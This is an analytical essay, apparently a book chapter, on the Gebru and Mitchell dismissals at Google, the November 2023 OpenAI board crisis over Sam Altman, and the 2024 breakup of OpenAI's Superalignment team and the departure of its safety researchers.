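While the Anthropic group was preparing to leave OpenAI, Google was in a public fight over a paper. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team, which studied the harm AI systems can do. Gebru was already well known for showing that facial analysis systems made more mistakes on darker-skinned people. In 2020 she and several co-authors, inside and outside Google, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that training these models used a lot of energy, that the training text was too vast for anyone to check for prejudice, and that readers could mistake fluent output for understanding. Google's own products relied on such models.

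Managers told the Google authors to withdraw the paper or remove their names. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, later told employees that Gebru had not followed the review procedure and that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", according to *Thousands petition Google for more answers on departed researcher* (2020). Other Google researchers replied on Twitter that his account did not match their experience of review.

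Gebru told her managers that she would discuss a leaving date if they did not meet certain conditions, including telling her who had objected to the paper. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising the leadership's approach to research and diversity. Google then ended her employment immediately, citing the email. In a statement quoted by DIGIT, the company said it accepted "her decision to resign", but Gebru wrote on Twitter that Dean had fired her.

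Google's description is hard to defend, because she had offered to leave later and on conditions, and the company chose the date and the reason. Her colleagues probably cared less about the wording than about how quickly Google acted. She was a team leader who had objected to a decision about a paper, and within days she had lost access to her work account.

Her supporters wrote an open letter accusing Google of racism, research censorship and retaliation. TechTarget reported that they demanded to know why managers had rejected the paper and asked for clear rules for reviewing AI research at the company. At that point 591 Google employees had signed. The count eventually reached 2,695 Google employees and 4,302 people from universities, other companies and civil society. Some students and young tech workers also pledged not to work for Google. The staff signatures show that anger spread well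 beyond one team and that many employees were still willing to criticise Google under their own names.

Mitchell was one of the most outspoken. Google suspended her access in January 2021 after she used a script to search her emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, and dismissed her in February. It accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data outside the company. This charge was more specific than any Google had made against Gebru, and it may well be a legitimate reason to dismiss someone, but it arose directly from the dispute. Samy Bengio, the senior manager over both women, had publicly supported Gebru and resigned in April. His farewell message didn't mention either of them, so it isn't certain that he left in protest.

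### What Google's researchers could write

Google had begun to restrict papers before any of this. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) describes a new review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting certain projects. Three employees told the reporters, Dave and Dastin, that the policy dated from June 2020, about six months before Gebru left. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a version of the same report, lists China, the oil industry, religion, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services among the sensitive topics.

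In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. One paper was about recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests YouTube videos. The draft, as quoted in Hasnain's repost of a Reuters story, raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation and contribute to political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The published paper instead emphasised that these systems could promote accurate information and fairness.

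Public relations staff can catch careless claims, but the manager in this case asked for a change of tone, which has nothing to do with accuracy or trade secrets. Readers of the published paper could not have known that the researchers had once been more worried.

In February 2021 Google put Marian Croak, an engineering executive, in charge of its work on responsible AI. It promised new procedures for sensitive departures and tied senior managers' performance reviews partly to diversity goals. Research managers told staff that they were testing a questionnaire to identify risky papers early, and that most papers would need no extra vetting. These changes answered the complaint about unclear rules, but managers still made the final decision on publication. Google DeepMind tightened its limits on publication again years later.

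### Why the outcomes differed

The Anthropic founders could take their research programme with them because they had the right mix of people and could raise money for chips. OpenAI kept its models and product and continued its language research. The industry ended up with two programmes instead of one, which fits the finding that émigré chemists brought new researchers into their fields in America. The exits also clustered among close collaborators, as turnover research would predict, but they planned their departure together, so this is weak evidence that one resignation causes another.

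Gebru and her co-authors still published their paper in March 2021, and Google's attempt to stop it made it far better known. At the end of that year she founded an independent research institute. An outside institute can criticise published models but can't examine systems that Google hasn't released, and that access was part of the value of having an ethics team inside the company.

The effect on researchers who stayed at Google is harder to measure, because someone who decides not to start a paper on recommendation systems leaves no record of the decision. A fall in the number of critical papers would not show that the dismissals were the cause, since the stricter review came first. A reasonable test would follow the same authors before June 2020, between June and December, and after Gebru left, and compare their papers on the listed topics with their other work. It would also need their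 drafts, because a paper can pass the review with its most critical paragraph removed.

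## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

In November 2023, four OpenAI directors who had lost confidence in the chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed him. They announced this on a Friday, and by the following Tuesday the board had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors lost their seats. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei had earlier left OpenAI after losing confidence in the people running it.

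The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors who owned no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University centre on security and emerging technology. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman, held the other two seats.

As with Musk's own exit, much of the detail about Altman's dismissal comes from Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever gave sworn testimony to lawyers in October 2025, and the jury heard from him and other participants in May 2026. No court has ruled on whether their accounts of the dismissal are true. The jurors answered only questions about whether Musk had sued in time (The Decoder, 2026). They decided that any harm to him occurred before cut-off dates in 2021 and 2022 (International Business Times Australia, *Musk-Altman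 Feud Latest*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

Most of the witnesses have something at stake. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, now runs a competing lab. Sutskever does too, but he also owns OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, as WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports, and he believed OpenAI was paying his legal fees. These financial ties make his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible, since he would lose money if it damaged the company.

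### How the directors built their case

Murati had first taken her complaints to Altman. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field describes a document dated September 2022 in which Murati wrote that constant panic about projects and people was causing "chaos and churn". She wrote that staff talked about focus but did everything at once because leaders kept changing priorities and moving people around. She asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly so that she would not hear them from others.

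Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he thought it impossible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, for various reasons, which made the removal possible.

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman, as Robertson and Lopatto reported from the trial. After some discussion, one or more of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, using screenshots that came mostly or entirely from Murati. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email,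 because he believed Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. Sutskever also sent the board a critical memo about Brockman.

Sutskever's memo relied heavily on what Murati had told him. It included claims about why Altman had left Y Combinator, a start-up investor he used to run, and about Brockman's departure from the payments company Stripe. Sutskever had checked neither claim with the people who would know. In several places he suggested that the directors speak to particular colleagues, but he didn't know whether they had. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to those colleagues himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

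Murati's testimony is the stronger evidence on the allegation most relevant to safety, because she could speak to what Altman had told her and Sutskever could not. She testified that Altman had said OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever's memo had a section on what appears to be the same episode, concerning a model called GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

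Toner said the directors' own conversations with Murati had been a significant factor in the decision, so they did not depend on Sutskever alone. But they seem to have acted without hearing from several people who could have confirmed or contradicted the memo. Sutskever said his view of Altman hadn't changed, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Other parts of the memo dealt with rivalries among senior staff. Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's demands to run all of research and have Brockman fired. That dispute had ended three years earlier. The four directors had also disagreed among themselves. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that praised Anthropic, which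 Sutskever thought was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had at one point supported removing her from the board.

### Five days in November

The four directors signed the document ending Altman's employment on Thursday 16 November and announced the decision the next day. They wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities, but they gave no example. They named Murati interim chief executive, predicted a "seamless transition", and wrote that Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job.

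Brockman quit that day. Three more people, including Pachocki, had left by the evening, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). None of them could have known that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, would later offer them jobs, so their resignations are better evidence of strong feeling than most of what followed.

Over the weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders had left OpenAI in 2020 and would have returned to run it. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei sounding excited on a call but raising practical obstacles, which soon ended the talks. He was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more open to it and that Toner was the most supportive.

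OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever agreed that this might be true in some extreme case, but not in this one.

Meanwhile, Murati was trying to reverse the decision. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. Altman wrote that directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. Around 2.30 on Monday morning, Murati told him the talks were going very badly. She said the directors had given her their reasons why he couldn't be chief executive and wanted someone new that night. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, and said publicly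 that they stood by their decision.

Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff. More than 750 employees signed a letter to the directors threatening to resign and join the two men at Microsoft. Murati's name came first. Sutskever, who had helped bring about Altman's dismissal, signed three days after it was announced. On Monday morning Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that the directors were close to resigning, citing Sutskever's signature as a sign.

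On 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board. D'Angelo stayed, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Nadella later testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors in case Altman returned and had vetoed at least two, which he described as making suggestions.

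### Why the directors gave way

Murati had told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep him away from control of AGI. If she was right, the staff's threat to resign would not have worried them much.

But the employees would have kept working on AGI at Microsoft, under Altman, where OpenAI's nonprofit board would have had no authority over them. Directors who thought Altman should not control advanced AI would then have kept the company's name but lost any say over what he did. This is probably why Microsoft's offer mattered so much. The offer also made the threat to leave believable, because staff no longer had to find hundreds of jobs or a new supply of chips.

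In Hirschman's terms, the letter combined exit and voice, since its signatories used the threat of leaving to make the directors listen, and almost none of them had to leave. Murati still worried about losing staff to rivals. On Monday she asked Nadella for a public statement supporting the team, because it was important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. She testified that both men's companies had tried to recruit OpenAI's staff during the crisis, according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*.

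The directors' silence also helped their opponents. Sutskever had insisted on secrecy, and Toner complained that Murati had shown no interest in telling her team how much her own criticism of Altman had contributed to the firing. A detailed explanation would probably have exposed Sutskever and Murati as sources. Without one, hundreds of employees had to guess why the board had fired Altman, and most of their guesses reflected badly on the board.

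### How to read the staff letter

OpenAI had about 770 employees. More than 700 of them signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg. Field's higher count of more than 750 would be at least 97% of the staff. Depending on the count, between 20 and 70 people did not sign.

At least five things could have produced such a figure, so it is not necessarily a measure of how popular Altman was.

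One possible explanation for the letter is that staff genuinely supported Altman. In that case, they would have wanted him back even if the directors had explained themselves well, and people who had clashed with him would have refused to sign. But Murati and Sutskever both signed. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, and Sutskever had recommended firing him. Sutskever said he signed to save the company, according to Fortune (2026). These two cases don't show why everyone else signed, but they do show that someone could sign while having little confidence in Altman.

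Staff may instead have been angry about a decision that nobody had explained. If so, fewer would have signed the letter had the board published its evidence, and the letter would have been mainly about procedure. It was partly about procedure. The signatories objected to "the process" by which the directors had removed Altman and Brockman, and to the directors' decision to replace Murati within two days. It is impossible to check whether fewer would have signed, because the board kept its evidence private. Complaining about process also allowed people who disagreed about Altman to sign the same text.

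Money may also have motivated employees to sign. OpenAI was preparing a sale that would let them sell shares to investors, and those shares would be worth little if the company fell apart. If so, employees with the most shares to sell should have signed soonest, and recent hires with none should have been less keen to sign. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this. Moving to Microsoft would also have put the sale at risk, so the threat to leave protected employees' shares only if it worked. Sutskever denied that he had been worried about his own shares.

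If employees signed because of Microsoft's offer, signing should have increased sharply once they knew they had jobs to go to, especially among those who could not afford to be unemployed. The offer explains why they could threaten to leave at little risk, but not why they wanted to. The campaign also seems to have begun before the offer was settled, because Altman asked Murati during their overnight exchange whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati thought it would make no difference.

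That exchange also makes pressure from colleagues more plausible. The employees' letter was part of a negotiation, and Altman was discussing its timing with the woman whose name would appear first on it. Hundreds of employees were also posting hearts on social media in support of him, so anyone could see who was taking part. An employee who expected him to return had good reason to avoid being one of the few who hadn't signed. If pressure was important, signatures should have come in faster as the total rose, whole teams should have signed together, and an anonymous poll would have found much less support.

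The total number of signatures is consistent with any of these explanations. If 300 people had signed because they wanted Altman back, and another 450 only after most of their team had signed, the list would look the same as if all 750 had been devoted to him. Distinguishing these cases would require knowing when each person signed, which team they were on, and how many shares they could have sold.

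The people who didn't sign would be the most useful to hear from, but almost nothing is public about them. Some may have agreed with the board. Others may have been on leave, asleep in another time zone, or on a work visa that made threatening to resign risky. Even in the unlikely case that all of them backed the board, counting them would miss earlier supporters who signed, such as Sutskever.

The letter shows that nearly all employees were willing to take a public position against the directors, and suggests that most wanted OpenAI to survive. There could still have been a good deal of discontent about how Altman ran the company. Sutskever hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. CTech reports that he avoided the internet that weekend and at first did not know about the revolt.

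### The WilmerHale review and the two boards' accounts

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. The board announced the results in March 2024 but published only a summary (OODA Loop, 2024). Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had gained their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. That gave them a reason to prefer a conclusion that avoided further conflict, though Sutskever said he knew of nothing that cast doubt on their independence.

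According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the previous directors, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The directors expected the dismissal to reduce management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They acted quickly, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond. WilmerHale found that they had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

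WilmerHale concluded that the board's original statement had accurately described the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman. This doesn't settle whether he had misled them, since the directors could have been mistaken. The firm also found that his conduct did not mandate removal, but a board doesn't need such conduct to dismiss a chief executive. It may dismiss him because it can no longer rely on what he tells it, which is the reason these directors gave.

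*OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (Techlife News, 2024) quotes a joint statement in which Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". At the trial two years later, Toner said no single act had caused the dismissal and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. She said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and had not been surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a former director testified that Altman's deceptions had fostered a toxic culture of lying at the company.

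Speaking for the new board in March 2024, Taylor accepted that the earlier directors had acted in good faith, but said the dismissal was simply the result of a breakdown in trust. The new board unanimously declared Altman and Brockman the right leaders. In court in 2026, Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright" with him and his fellow directors. Taylor could speak from experience only about the period after he joined, so his testimony is weak evidence about how Altman had treated the previous board.

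People disagree much less about how the directors carried out the dismissal. Nadella called it "amateur city" and said he never got a clear explanation of what Altman was supposed to have concealed. Sutskever, who still defended his reasons for wanting Altman gone, said that the board had rushed and lacked experience, and that its legal advice "wasn't very good". Murati also blamed the directors' handling of the dismissal for the chaos that followed.

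Little in the record supports the common description of the crisis as a fight between those who wanted to slow AI down and those who wanted to speed it up. WilmerHale rejected that description, and Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related". But the dispute still mattered for safety. If a chief executive gives a false account of whether a model can skip its safety review, as Murati said Altman did, that is both a management problem and a failure of one of the few checks between a finished model and its release. Even if the directors acted only because they had lost trust in Altman, they could still have been right to worry about what this meant for safety.

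### What each side learned

OpenAI's employees learned that they could defeat the board by threatening to leave together, provided that someone was ready to hire them. The board kept its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but in practice any later board using that right would need to explain its decision to staff and have some idea of how Microsoft or another rich company would respond.

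Directors and executives could draw a different lesson from what happened to the people involved, which is that opposing Altman put their positions at risk. Toner and McCauley lost their positions, although D'Angelo, who had also voted for the dismissal, kept his seat. Pachocki, who had resigned on the first day, came back and later became chief scientist, the job Sutskever held at the time of the dismissal. Murati remained chief technology officer until September 2024, perhaps partly because she had publicly joined the campaign to bring Altman back. Toner thought Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow without realising that "she was the wind". Murati has since defended her conduct, and said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly.

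The new board adopted stricter rules on conflicts of interest, added three directors, and gave Altman back his seat. It also created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report wrongdoing, which might have helped in 2023. But anonymity is less useful to a chief scientist whose complaint is about conversations with only two other people, since Altman could easily work out who had reported them.

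It is unclear whether Altman ran the company much differently after his return. Murati testified that he kept postponing important decisions and telling people what he thought they wanted to hear, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report relaying Forbes. This is one executive's account, and she was already complaining about him in 2022.

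Sutskever's position over the next six months is the least documented part of the story. He formally remained with the company but was no longer a director. His Superalignment team, which he still considered to be doing OpenAI's most important long-term work, had therefore lost its leader's vote on the board, and with it some of its ability to get what it needed from the rest of the company. WIRED reports that he and his former allies tried to repair their relationship, but OpenAI's lawyer told the court that he had been estranged from Altman and Brockman ever since the dismissal. Brockman had once described himself and Sutskever as "joined at the hip". Asked under oath why he had resigned in May 2024, Sutskever did not mention the dismissal and said he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company.

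## The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team and the departures of 2024

OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in July 2023, ten months before Sutskever left in May 2024. He and Jan Leike led the team, which was given four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The method behind InstructGPT relied on people judging a model's answers. When OpenAI announced the team, it said it expected this method to stop working once models produced work too advanced for people to judge.

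The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast numbers of chips to work out how to align more powerful systems. The team would use AI to help people evaluate other AI, search automatically for harmful behaviour, and deliberately train badly behaved models to check that its methods caught them. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined.

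### What OpenAI promised and what the team received

OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike said at the time that this was "not a small amount". The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it reported the pledge, so its readers could easily have thought OpenAI was promising a fifth of all its computing power until 2027.

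The words "to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a lab starts with 100 units of computing power and doubles its supply every year, a fixed 20 units falls from 20% of the total to 10% after one year and 1.25% after four. Zack Stein-Perlman made this point in a comment that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI*, and was puzzled that people considered the commitment a big one.

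OpenAI also did not specify how the 20% would be spread over the four years. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that nobody had explained whether the team would get 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. At 5 units a year, the share in the example above would fall from 5% at the start to about 0.3% at the end.

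OpenAI pledged the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", not to the Superalignment team alone, and said in the announcement that many teams would contribute. It could therefore have counted other teams' work towards the 20%, though it has not publicly said that it did.

Kahn's six sources agreed that the team never came close to getting the promised fifth of compute, but none of them gave the actual share. The team received its normal allocation through a budget that OpenAI revised every quarter. Between revisions, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

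OpenAI had three more years to provide the computing power, so these accounts don't prove that it broke its promise. But it is hard to see why a company that meant to keep the promise would routinely refuse small requests from the team it had called its main research bet. How often other teams' requests succeeded also matters, since managers may have been refusing nearly everyone.

The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips had prevented more ambitious projects.

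Five of the sources said that the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return. He had no access to the team's research and, contrary to some reports, did not direct it remotely. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. The sixth source said that the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Both accounts could be true if Sutskever had been getting the team a little more than it would otherwise have received.

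### Two dismissals in April 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which relays a report by The Information, says the dismissals followed an internal investigation but doesn't identify what the two researchers had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on Superalignment and was an ally of Sutskever. Izmailov had also worked on the team but had moved to research on reasoning, so only Aschenbrenner's dismissal directly reduced its staff.

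Aschenbrenner gave his account in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security and shared it with the board. In it he warned that the Chinese Communist Party might steal the company's "key algorithmic secrets", according to Futurism. He said the human resources department then gave him a formal warning and called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive". Before dismissing him, the company also questioned him about his views on AI progress and his team's loyalty.

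The alleged leak was a document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, NDTV reports. The company reportedly objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which it considered confidential. He denied that the document was sensitive. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he also claims that OpenAI told him the memo to the board was a reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his dismissal.

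Both sides agree that he shared the document, but they disagree about whether this was a serious breach and whether OpenAI would have dismissed him for it if he hadn't written to the board. The date alone seems a weak reason to dismiss someone, because in July 2023 OpenAI had publicly said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and had set the team a deadline of 2027. But a company can reasonably want to keep its planning assumptions private, even if they resemble its public statements. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell whether the leak was the real reason or an excuse.

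The dismissals may also have discouraged other researchers from consulting people outside the company. Outside advice matters more in safety research than in most product work, because researchers at rival labs and universities study the same problems and might find mistakes that colleagues miss. Aschenbrenner himself did well after leaving. Two months after his dismissal, he published a widely read essay on the future of AI, which he then used as the investment thesis for a hedge fund (Fortune, 2025).

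### Sutskever and Leike leave

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under its current leaders, and that he was leaving for a project that was personally very meaningful to him. Leike's announcement was just "I resigned." A colleague, Carroll Wainwright, wrote that nobody had pushed harder than Leike to make AGI safe and that the company would be poorer without him (Fortune, 15 May 2024).

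Two days later Leike explained his departure in a series of posts. He wrote that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and the effects on society. He was not confident it was on course to solve these problems. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power "over the past few months" and that, over the past years, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny ...".

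He did not name Altman or mention the board crisis. He asked the people who stayed to change the culture and said he was counting on them. In Hirschman's terms, he chose exit for himself and asked his former colleagues to use voice, though he had just concluded that his own voice was not enough there.

OpenAI then told the team's remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was dissolving the team and moving them to other groups. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also spread their safety or responsibility staff across other teams. The companies argued that safety work benefits from happening throughout the company, while critics replied that a dedicated team is more likely to get resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment fits the critics' argument poorly, because it was a dedicated team that had been publicly promised resources and still could not get enough chips. A team like this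 probably also needs a senior manager who will fight for its budget.

Altman replied to Leike's posts the same day, saying that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman published a longer answer the next morning. They pointed to OpenAI's work on releasing GPT-4 safely and to its Preparedness Framework, and said that more capable models would require "an enormous amount of foundational work". They said they were not sure when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for releases, but that it was "ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

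They did not mention the 20% pledge, although the shortage of computing power was one of Leike's most specific complaints. Kahn interpreted their answer as favouring tests of models already in development over theoretical work on how to control much more powerful ones. If so, they disagreed with Leike about which research was useful as well as how much of it to do. The blogger thezvi, who is very critical of OpenAI, thought the statement contained no new information.

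Later that month OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman was one of its leaders. As chief executive, he was therefore helping to advise the board on his own safety decisions. He left the committee in September, when Zico Kolter became its chair.

### How many safety researchers left

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had quit in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. In August he estimated that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman.

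The named departures fit his estimate fairly well. These eight plus Sutskever and Leike make ten. In May thezvi had listed five other safety researchers who had left in the previous six months: Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, William Saunders, Ryan Lowe and Kokotajlo. That makes 15, or 14 without Izmailov, who had already moved to other work. Kokotajlo didn't publish his list, so he may have counted a different 14.

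About 47% is a very high proportion to lose in several months. At a turnover rate of one in seven a year, a group of 30 would lose about four people in a year. But the figure depends heavily on who counts as working on AGI safety. Kokotajlo meant people concerned with the long-term risks of very capable systems, not all of OpenAI's safety staff. In May, Goldman had reported in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (2024) that many dozens of employees still worked on AI safety more broadly, which includes preventing ChatGPT from giving dangerous instructions.

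He said that he couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready to handle it. He thought the departures were uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up". Some of his friends were still working on AGI safety at OpenAI, and some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate, but it did not dispute his numbers in its reported reply.

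### The exits from August to November

Schulman left for Anthropic in August. He had taken on more responsibility for alignment after Leike's departure, and said he wanted to focus on alignment research and return to hands-on technical work. He denied that he was leaving because OpenAI failed to support this research. His stated reason therefore falls under leaving for other research, although Goldman's article includes him among the AGI safety researchers OpenAI lost. His praise for OpenAI may have been partly politeness, but a senior researcher could leave without being polite, as Leike had done three months earlier.

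On 25 September Murati, McGrew and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research, announced that they were leaving. Murati said she wanted time and space for her own exploration, McGrew said he needed a break, and Zoph said he was making a personal decision about the next stage of his career. None of them gave a specific objection to OpenAI. Altman said that they had decided independently and that he was announcing the changes together to make the handover easier.

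Murati's later testimony about Altman's honesty suggests that her farewell message left out a good deal. But she was also one of the managers who had refused computing power to Superalignment, so it is hard to see her as one of the safety-minded staff leaving a reckless chief executive. She later founded Thinking Machines Lab, where Zoph joined her before returning to OpenAI. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, on the day of the three announcements Altman also created a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam, the former intern who had once challenged Musk over safety. Its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission rather than to find ways to control advanced models.

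Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October after more than six years. His team studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, but he said he was leaving mostly for more independence, including freedom from OpenAI's limits on what he could publish. OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other groups.

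In August, Kokotajlo had similarly complained of a chilling effect on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what OpenAI considered appropriate to publish. He had left four months earlier, so he was probably describing the period before April or relying on what friends told him. Brundage's resignation supports his claim that there were limits on publishing, but not necessarily his account of who imposed them. Google's researchers had made much the same complaint in 2020.

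Lilian Weng, the vice-president who led OpenAI's work on safety systems, announced in November that she was leaving. She said that after seven years she was ready for something new, and raised no objection to the company's conduct. She later joined Thinking Machines Lab.

None of the six gave neglect of safety as their main reason for leaving. Leike and Kokotajlo had done so in the spring, but those who left later included people with different jobs and, judging by their statements, different motives. The statements are incomplete evidence, because people who plan to start or join a company have a reason to avoid a public fight, and OpenAI's exit contracts had until recently made criticism very expensive.

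The departures weakened the company's internal oversight. In May OpenAI named five staff specialists to its new safety committee, including Schulman, Weng and Aleksander Mądry, who then ran the preparedness team. OpenAI moved Mądry to research on reasoning in July. Of the five, only Matt Knight, the head of security, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, were still in similar jobs at OpenAI by the end of the year.

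### Did the board crisis cause the exits?

Gizmodo pointed out in May 2024 that several people who worked on safety or spoke openly about it had left OpenAI in the six months after the directors' failed attempt to remove Altman. The board crisis may not have caused these departures, since OpenAI had also lost much of its senior safety staff at the end of 2020 without one.

A person with inside knowledge told Vox, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that trust in Altman had collapsed "bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one". Kokotajlo said that Altman's return and the removal of directors concerned with AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal" for him, but he had been considering leaving before the board crisis and regretted not having done so.

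Leike's complaints also seem to have begun earlier, since he wrote that safety had been losing ground for years. Fast Company Middle East adds that his name was not on the staff letter demanding Altman's return, and infers that his problems with Altman were older. This is weak evidence of his views before the dismissal, because the letter was written afterward and people could have had many reasons for not signing.

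The best evidence that the crisis had an effect is Superalignment's worsening shortage of computing power, which five people described. The crisis plausibly contributed to it by removing Sutskever from daily work, which left nobody on the team with comparable influence. This also fits the prediction that a lab team suffers when it loses the person who could get it chips. However, the sixth source's account limits how much of the shortage the crisis can explain.

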